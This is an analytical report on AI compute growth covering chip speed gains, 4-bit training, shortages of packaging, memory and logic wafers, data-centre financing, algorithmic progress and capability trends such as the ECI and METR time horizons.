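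Competition may stop training runs from getting longer before other limits do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI was under too much market pressure in 2025 to begin another run lasting many months and then refine the result.

Run length is the driver with the best-argued limit, but it has become one of the hardest to observe, which makes it difficult to check whether runs are still lengthening. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, probably trained for 90 to 165 days. The trend implies about four months for that date, in the middle of the range, and seven and a half months by December 2026. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The group's November 2026 dashboard still lists longer training as a source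 of growth, but its 5-fold rate is an average since 2020 and would hardly move if runs had stopped lengthening a year ago.

### Where the speed of a chip came from

Operations per second per chip can be split further. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who led the exascale design described earlier, does this for the company's GPUs in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024). He reports that the Blackwell-generation B200 of 2024 is about 5,000 times faster at inference (running a trained model) than the K20X of 2012.

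| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic | 12.5 | 30% |
| Better manufacturing | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 8% |
| A second die | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 4,800 | 100% |

Chip performance in Nvidia's series doubles every year, much faster than the 1.41-fold annual growth in Epoch's decomposition. The series uses the fastest number format each chip offers for inference and counts operations that the chip skips because they involve zeros. Training usually needs higher-precision formats, and developers don't always have the latest chips.

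Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of three in twelve years, or about 10 percent a year. Dally points out in a talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), that the spacing of the wires shrank by less than a factor of three, although the generation names fell from 28 nanometres to 4, which suggests a factor of seven.

Several of the larger gains have calculable limits. A GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs. A single multiplication and addition takes 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used to take 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Nvidia then added instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers, which cut the overhead to about 11 percent of the arithmetic. Removing the rest would make the chip at most 1.11 times as efficient. This driver supplied 30 percent of the growth and is now almost used up, as the wasted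 space on Moore's memory chips was in 1975.

To let a chip skip zeros, developers set two of every four weights, the adjustable numbers in a model, to zero after training and then retrain the others. Skipping the zeros doubles inference speed, but Nvidia quotes its chips' training speeds without it.

The gain from the second die comes partly from how chips are counted. A lithography machine can expose only a limited area at a time, and Nvidia joins two dies of that maximum size in the B200 and counts them as one GPU. Dally said Nvidia had "kind of cheated". In a decomposition, counting them this way shifts growth from the number of chips to the speed per chip, although the manufacturer still has to make twice as much silicon.

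Comparing the breakdown with an earlier version shows how much the Blackwell generation relied on such steps. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* gives Dally's 2023 factors as 16 for number formats, 12.5 for instructions, 2 for skipping zeros and 2.5 for manufacturing, which multiply to 1,000. The 2024 total is 4.8 times as large. A shorter format and a second die each account for a factor of 2, and manufacturing for 1.2.

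The next generation, Rubin, was 3.5 times faster than Blackwell without repeating either of those two steps. According to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the Rubin GPU reaches 35 petaflops in 4-bit training with the same number of dies and the same number format as Blackwell. (These petaflops count operations on 4-bit numbers, so they are not comparable with the TOP500's 64-bit ones.) Someone who assumed in 2024 that neither step could be repeated might have expected a gain of only about 20 percent. Newer manufacturing explains some of the 3.5-fold increase, but the rest has no published breakdown.

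The gain is much smaller for anyone who still trains with 16-bit numbers. At 16 bits, Rubin reaches 4 petaflops, compared with about 1 for the H100, and the second die accounts for a factor of two in that fourfold increase. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers increases performance by a further factor of nearly nine.

### Training with four bits

Halving the length of numbers cuts the energy needed to multiply them to about a quarter because, as in long multiplication by hand, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Shorter numbers also take less energy to move. In Dally's figures, the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 gave a factor of 16, but halving from 8 bits to 4 gave only a factor of 2. Rubin's training speeds show the same factor of 2 from 8 bits to 4.

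A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Nvidia's format compensates by storing an 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. Training is harder than inference at this precision because it makes a vast number of small corrections to the model's weights, and rounding errors can accumulate.

Nvidia first showed that training with 4-bit numbers could work on a large scale in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Its engineers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and the results closely tracked those of 8-bit training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model with 550 billion parameters that the company then trained in the same format on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, the engineers switched a copy of the model to 16-bit numbers and trained it further for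 comparison. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, averaged less than 0.4 percent higher with 4-bit numbers.

Neither model used four bits throughout. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the last 15 percent of the layers and several other parts used more than four bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is necessary. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with an improved method became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used four bits. With the last 15 percent of the layers in 16 bits, it trained stably to a trillion tokens, with a loss just under 1.2 percent higher than in full 16-bit training. The team also found that short tests are misleading because the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

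These exceptions are expensive. If 15 percent of the arithmetic runs in 16 bits on a Rubin GPU, the average peak speed is

1 / (0.85/35 + 0.15/4) = 16 petaflops

That is less than half of the advertised 35 petaflops, and slightly below the 17.5 that Rubin offers for 8-bit training, though 8-bit training usually has exceptions that slow it down too. If the exceptional layers could use 8 bits instead of 16, the average would be about 30 petaflops. So for a while, engineers can speed up training by removing exceptions, without a new format.

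Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more would reach a single bit. If each doubled chip speed, those two would make chips four times faster, provided models could still learn from such coarse numbers. Dally says that formats can go well below four bits and that clever coding can even store a symbol in less than one bit. He expects the next steps to be harder than the earlier ones but sees "room for a bunch of doublings".

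### What final training runs leave out

Epoch's figures for training compute cover the final run, the one that produces the released model. Developers use far more compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their accounts to go public. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

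The compute used for a company's final training runs and its total compute use can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found that extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns. Over the same period, OpenAI's projected annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. The growth trend for its final runs therefore probably broke in 2025, while its total compute use kept growing about fourfold a year.

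A company's chips are busy all year, whether with one long run or ten short ones, so its total research compute depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation, not on the length of any run. If runs stop lengthening in 2027, the trend in compute for final training runs may break without any slowdown in total research compute.

A company can also enlarge its final training run by cutting back on experiments. Raising the run's share of research compute from 10 to 50 percent would make it five times larger with no new chips. That would offset the loss of nearly four years of 1.53-fold annual growth in training time. The company could do this only once, and it would have less compute left for finding better algorithms.

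Even a count of all operations would miss some of the progress, because it counts a 4-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one and leaves out the performance of the rest of the system. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold.

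## Which supplies limit the growth of AI computing capacity?

Final training runs, experiments and everyday use of AI models share the chips installed in the world's data centres. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity suppliers add each quarter. These additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, they double every nine months.

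An earlier fit, reported in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, hid this slowdown because it used one growth rate for the whole period since 2022. That rate, 3.3-fold a year, is too low for 2023 and too high for the years after it. Growth may have slowed again since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin by July 2026.

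AI chips depend on very few suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the processor dies, known as logic, on its most advanced production lines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Advanced packaging connects the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring, and nearly all high-end AI chips use TSMC's version, CoWoS. A chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three, called the binding constraint, determines how many chips can be finished.

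In 2025, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were much scarcer than advanced logic, so extra logic wafers would have produced hardly any more AI chips. Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic.

### Estimating the use of each part

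Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) follows these shares by quarter through 2024 and 2025. For each part,

share used = chips made × amount per chip / world supply

The number of chips comes mostly from the designers' revenue and estimated prices. The amount per chip comes from published specifications, with an allowance for dies and packages that fail. Epoch AI estimates the supply of each part in a different way:

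- **Logic.** TSMC publishes its revenue from each chip generation. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometre wafers. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90 percent of the market, world supply was about 445,000.
- **Packaging.** TSMC does not disclose its capacity. Analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and Epoch AI draws a straight line between such points.
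- **Memory.** Micron put the value of the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Quarterly values come from the manufacturers' revenue and market shares.

Parts go into a chip at least two months before the designer sells it, so the estimates date the parts' use earlier than the sale. The estimates also count parts in chips that designers had made but not sold. Counting these unsold chips matters most for Nvidia, which held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026.

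The annual shares are fairly robust. Epoch AI repeated the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. For 2025 as a whole, estimated use of packaging almost never exceeded supply, and estimated use of HBM exceeded supply in about 5 percent of cases. Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68 percent, compared with Epoch AI's 69 percent. The two disagree more about smaller buyers, and the bank JP Morgan's figure for Google's packaging is almost a fifth higher than Epoch AI's.

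Estimates for single quarters are much less certain, because a timing shift of a few weeks can move some chips into another quarter. One Epoch AI publication assumes that logic dies are finished 16 weeks before a chip ships, while another assumes 10 weeks. The second publication's shares for 2025 are slightly below the figures above, at about 87 percent for packaging, 90 percent for HBM and 10 percent for logic. These differences don't change which parts were scarce.

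### From packaging to memory

| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging (CoWoS) | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the binding constraint in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity quickly, and the four designers' share of it fell to 83 percent in the second quarter of 2025. But the newer type of CoWoS that Nvidia's Blackwell chips need remained scarce in mid-2025, even as stocks of chips packaged with an older type built up.

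The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) tightened as the packaging shortage eased, partly because designers put more memory into each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, and the B300, a later Blackwell chip, has 288. Nvidia's spending on HBM nearly tripled in 2025, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, while the whole HBM market doubled. By the second half of the year, the four designers were buying almost all the HBM that memory makers could produce. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

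American export controls that took effect at the end of December 2024 largely ended sales of the memory to Chinese companies, which had been large buyers. These companies stocked up before the new restrictions began. Samsung alone shipped them about 7 million stacks that December, worth some $1.4 billion, or almost a fifth of the world market for the quarter.

As a result, the jump from 64 to 85 percent in the table overstates how much American demand grew. Epoch AI's dollar figures imply that the four designers' use of HBM rose by about 15 percent between those quarters. The rest of the jump came from a smaller market and the loss of the Chinese buyers. The controls freed some memory for American designers for a few months, until their own growing demand used it up.

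Export controls also wasted packaging capacity. In April 2025, the United States restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, leaving the company with 600,000 to 700,000 chips it could not sell. Epoch AI estimates that most of them were packaged between December 2024 and February 2025, when CoWoS capacity was scarcest.

Spending on parts for the four designers' chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of this spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48 to 56 percent for early 2024 and 60 to 67 percent for late 2025, so the rise is clear. But the ranges overlap if the cost of every part is off in the least favourable direction.

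A part's share of cost is a poor guide to scarcity, however. Packaging never made up more than about a fifth of the cost, yet it held back the whole industry for two quarters. Memory's share would have risen even without a shortage, because newer chips contain more of it.

### Advanced logic in 2026

AI designers could get more logic wafers in 2025 by outbidding other buyers, because the same production lines also make chips for phones and PCs. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together. The designers' share of logic wafers grew from about 7 percent in 2024 to 10 percent in 2025, and at that compound growth rate it would take almost seven years to reach 100 percent.

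The shortage came within months. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported in June that TSMC could not meet demand for 3-nanometre wafers even with 160,000 to 175,000 a month, 20 to 30 percent more than Epoch AI's estimate for late 2025. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that by September, 3-nanometre wafers, the newer 2-nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all in short supply.

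AI's low share of the wafer supply was misleading for two reasons. Other customers were using most of the rest, and not all of them gave up their wafers. The share also combined 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre wafers. Most of Nvidia's chips in 2025 used the 5-nanometre family, but Rubin uses 3-nanometre wafers, which made up little more than a third of the supply that Epoch AI had counted.

### Electricity and buildings

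Finished chips need a building with power and cooling. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power demand of all AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses.

Builders have so far found power quickly for the largest sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and builders can turn empty land into a working site in under two years. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At those rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing per watt must have grown about 1.4-fold a year. On a log scale, power accounts for 70 percent of the growth in capacity and efficiency for 30 percent. If sites stopped getting more power, their capacity would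 grow only about 1.4-fold a year.

Plans known in mid-2026 fell somewhat short of the trend. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s, while extrapolating the trend gives about 5.2 million. The shortfall may mean little, since a company that broke ground in the second half of 2026 could still open a larger site by then.

Construction delays held back at least one large buyer in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries". Microsoft had the money but was waiting for computing facilities that other companies were building.

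TSMC sees chips as the scarcer input. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that the company checked its customers' orders against their finances, their data-centre construction and the available electricity, and sent a team to the United States to look. It concluded that demand still exceeded what it could make and that supply would be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC had an interest in reassuring investors while chip shares were falling, but it would also lose money if it built factories that nobody needed.

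Both accounts can be true, because the scarcest input can differ from buyer to buyer. One company may have chips and no building for them while another has an empty building. World capacity is the sum of what each company can run, so more than one shortage can slow its growth at the same time.

### Spending more than operations bring in

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. For years they paid for new data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted trends that showed this cash flow growing 23 percent a year and capital spending growing 70 percent. On these trends, spending overtakes cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, or anywhere from the second to the fourth depending on the starting date of the fit.

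Capital spending has now overtaken operating cash flow for the first time in data going back to 2011. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and took in $542.9 billion from operations. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the crossing in the second quarter, so the forecast was right to within about three months.

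For individual companies, the same method was much less accurate. It forecast that spending would first exceed operating cash flow in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. Alphabet's spending did so in both the second and third quarters of 2026, and Meta's did in the third. One quarter can be unusual, and 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, notes that Alphabet had just paid a $5.2 billion European fine, but the fine explains only part of its $9.1 billion shortfall. Microsoft, whose forecast date is not until 2028, still had $18.6 billion left over.

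Capital spending at the four largest cloud companies grew 108 percent year over year in the third quarter, while their operating cash flow grew only 10 percent, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026).

Once capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, the companies must cover the difference with savings, loans or new shares. If Epoch AI's two trends continued, the difference would be 28 percent of capital spending one year after that point and almost half after two years. If investors refused to fund it, capital spending could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, slowing from 70 percent a year to 23 percent even without a shortage of chips or electricity.

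Investors have so far funded this spending, but reluctantly. Alphabet raised about $41 billion from shares and debt in the third quarter, and the five companies cut their share buybacks by 83 percent in the first nine months of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes a steep fall in technology shares at the end of October partly to worry about this spending. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it reported results that beat expectations, and Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

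Sources disagree on whether money already limits growth. The Information calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on the case of Anthropic, which announced $50 billion of data-centre investment in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the project.

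Most of that debt relies on other companies' promises to cover losses. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, backs $30 billion of it. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on most of the backed debt but wanted 8.5 percent on another $4.5 billion that has no such backing and ranks lower for repayment. Google similarly backs the data-centre leases, and its parent company now spends more than its operating cash flow. The case shows that money was available, at a price, in the first half of 2026, but it is weaker evidence about 2027, when many more borrowers may want the same guarantees.

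### Shortages compared with the voltage limit

In the mid-2000s, leakage set a physical limit on lowering chip voltage that more money could not have overcome. A shortage of packaging or memory has no such physical cause and ends once suppliers have built enough new capacity, so forecasters need to estimate how long that will take.

Some shortages last much longer than others. Packaging eased within about half a year, while memory is likely to stay scarce for at least two years after 2025. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory, due to start mass production in the first half of 2028, according to 张's report on the company's earnings call, *台积电法说会*. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI designers' use of advanced logic wafers slightly more than doubled in 2025. If that growth continued, their use would triple in the year and a half before the factory opens, so a supplier that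 built only enough to meet today's shortage would still be short when its new lines started up.

Suppliers also have reasons to limit expansion, since a factory takes many years to earn back its cost and AI demand could fall in that time. TSMC said its total capacity had historically grown by less than 10 percent a year. Buyers can take on some of the risk, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines in them. But TSMC reports that chip-making equipment is also in short supply, so some of the extra money may go toward outbidding other buyers for the same machines.

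Growth in AI computing capacity could recover after a shortage, unlike growth in clock frequency, which never returned to its old rate after 2005. A forecaster who mistook a two-year shortage for a permanent limit would underestimate later capacity. So far, total capacity has shown no clear pause in growth. New capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year while the limiting supply changed from packaging to memory.

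### Which signs came early?

The share of supply that AI designers used identified the packaging shortage but gave little warning of the shortages in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic. The HBM share stayed between 64 and 68 percent throughout 2024 and then jumped. The logic share was still near 10 percent a few months before TSMC ran short. These figures came out only in 2026, so nobody could have used them to predict the shortages of 2024 and 2025.

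Prices and delivery times mostly confirmed shortages that had already begun. Reports of a 15 percent price rise for 3-nanometre wafers appeared alongside reports that TSMC could not meet demand. Microsoft announced the late deliveries when they were already reducing its spending. Statements that a part is sold out come earlier, because customers order ahead, but they can overstate the shortage. TSMC's chief executive had repeatedly described CoWoS as sold out through 2025 and into 2026, while the four designers' share of CoWoS fell to about 85 percent over that period.

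Chip designs were probably the most useful warning. Anyone who knew that the B300 would carry twice as much memory as the earlier H200, and how many B300s Nvidia planned to make, could have compared the memory needed with the amount memory makers planned to produce. The same calculation for Rubin would have pointed to 3-nanometre wafers as a limit. Like Borkar's 1999 extrapolation of the power equation, this method finds plans that cannot all come true. No published test shows how well it would have worked for AI chips.

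The published forecasts gave very little warning. On 8 May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that advanced logic would become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Four weeks later, TSMC's chief executive said "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" and conceded that demand had outstripped supply (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Epoch AI identified the right component but expected the problem to develop more slowly.

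It did not mention that packaging might become scarce again, which had happened by September. Epoch AI's own data suggested this possibility, because growth in CoWoS capacity was slowing. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024 and 1.9-fold during 2025, but analysts expected growth of only about 1.4-fold during 2026.

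## Do trends in AI inputs predict changes in AI capability?

Chips, power and money determine how much computing AI developers can do, but the quality of their models also depends on algorithms, which nobody can measure directly. A forecast based only on computing could therefore miss a change in capability. For example, the best models began to improve faster in 2024, just after growth in new computing capacity had slowed.

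### Algorithmic progress as a residual

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Researchers usually estimate it the way Solow estimated productivity, by crediting algorithms with whatever growth the measured inputs leave unexplained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the standard model as

capability = A × training compute

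Capability here is an index that would rise in proportion to compute if algorithms never changed. Dividing this index by compute gives A, the quality of the algorithms.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times more efficient each year. Training compute grew roughly ten-millionfold over about the same period, so algorithms accounted for 38 percent of the combined growth on a log scale.

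The estimate is a residual, so it includes unmeasured gains, such as those from cleaner data. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at MIT, has argued that the estimate may be about ten times too large, because efficiency and scale rose together and their effects are hard to separate.

Nobody knows the least compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance, so a forecaster cannot say how much of this residual is left, although Moore could for chip area.

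### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with individual innovations. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the innovations together improved efficiency only 7.9-fold. Even including other studies' estimates for changes the team couldn't test, such as better data, the total gain was below 100-fold.

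The team then compared designs at several scales. Before 2017, language models were commonly LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest target loss, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

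Another gain came from dividing compute differently. Developers who followed a 2020 study made their models too large and trained them on too little data. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced, showed that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. The mistake mattered little for small models but more for large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, about 10²² operations.

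| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of log growth |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total (from unrounded factors) | 3,360 | 100% |

Scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the log growth. Ho's total is still 6.5 times larger, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

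The extrapolation is long because the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters. Better tuning of the LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. However, the scale-dependent changes kept their majority share when the team made the difference between the two designs' scaling rates 25 percent larger or smaller.

If the result is right, measured algorithmic progress can continue without any new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case:

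capability = min(A, compute) × compute

Suppose A is 100. A developer with 10 units of compute gets a capability of 100, so dividing by compute gives a residual of 10. With 100 units, capability is 10,000 and the residual is 100. The usual accounting would count the rise in the residual as tenfold algorithmic progress, although the algorithm is the same.

The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. These models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

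A slowdown in compute could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would be too optimistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a less worrying explanation. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were building large models, and they might look for other kinds of algorithms if compute stopped growing.

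### Two measures of capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. A single test is of little use for long trends, because weak models score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so it can compare models that never took the same test. For a related index of mathematics questions, Epoch AI gives the formula

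chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 points and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The points have no meaning outside this scale. An overall score can also hide differences between fields. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering.

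The other main measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates each task, usually in software, by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

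A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. For the November 2026 update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the results useful.

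The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

### Faster progress without faster growth in compute

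Epoch AI looked for a break in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) using 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record. The best fit was two straight lines that meet in April 2024, with the record rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. Two lines beat one in 80 to 90 percent of resamples, depending on the criterion.

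| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity, growth factor per year | about 6 (2023) | 2.5 (since 2024) |
| ECI record, points per year | 8.3 (to April 2024) | 15.5 (to December 2025) |
| Time horizon, doubling time | 7 months (2019–2025) | 3.6 months (reported November 2026) |

The contrast is partly misleading, because world computing capacity kept growing after 2023 and the leading developers' share of it was rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Chips bought in the rush of 2023 would also have helped to train models released a year later.

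Even so, none of the measured inputs sped up enough to explain the break. Suppose the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With compute growing fivefold a year and algorithms improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. For the index to rise 1.85 times as fast, effective compute would have to grow about 150-fold a year (15^1.85). If compute still grew fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 30-fold a year instead of threefold. Under these assumptions, the whole break is part of the residual.

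### Reinforcement learning as the missing driver

The most likely explanation is that developers changed how they used their compute. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict text. In the newer kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers used this to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

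Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether progress has sped up by comparing how well eight curves predict four measures of capability. It fits each curve to early data, checks the predictions for the following six months, then adds another data point and repeats. Progress had sped up on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index). Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

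The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers hadn't focused on in reinforcement learning. The other measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. This pattern fits the explanation, but the WeirdML data include only about a year of older models, which is too little to rule out a break.

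The estimated break in April 2024 came five months before o1-preview, probably because Epoch AI's fitting method required the two trend lines to meet. If progress jumps and then continues at a faster rate, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one before the jump. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points per year, a jump of only about three points in September would put the meeting point in April. The record score actually rose from 132 points in May 2024 to 142 that December, a gain that would have taken 14 months at the old rate.

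A jump alone cannot explain the faster growth that followed. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in ordinary training compute. By the calculation above, that would account for one year of the extra algorithmic progress needed, but the faster trend had lasted 20 months by December 2025. Developers were also increasing the compute that models use while answering. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, we cannot tell from the data how much each contributed.

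### Whether anyone tracking inputs foresaw the break

No forecast published before 2024 seems to have used trends in inputs to predict the speed-up. Epoch AI split training compute into number of chips, training time and chip speed, with no term for how developers use the operations. Even in November 2025, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) took a constant seven-month doubling time as one of its starting facts.

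A forecaster would have had to track reinforcement learning and ordinary training separately anyway, because total training compute would have hidden the new driver. In notes on its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about 10 percent as much compute as ordinary training for OpenAI's o3, and between 10 and 100 percent as much for xAI's Grok 4. If ordinary training stays fixed, going from 10 to 100 percent multiplies reinforcement learning compute by ten but raises the total only 1.8-fold, from 1.1 to 2 times the compute for ordinary training.

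The same figures suggest a limit on the growth of reinforcement learning compute. Once reinforcement learning takes half of all training compute, developers can at most double its share by shifting compute from ordinary training. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute. This limits the input but not necessarily the results, because better methods could still make each operation more useful.

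People inside OpenAI had the best chance of predicting the break because they were building the models that caused it. Moore had a similar advantage in 1975. At best, outsiders could have noticed that a program can check answers in mathematics and programming. That would have suggested where progress might speed up, but not when.

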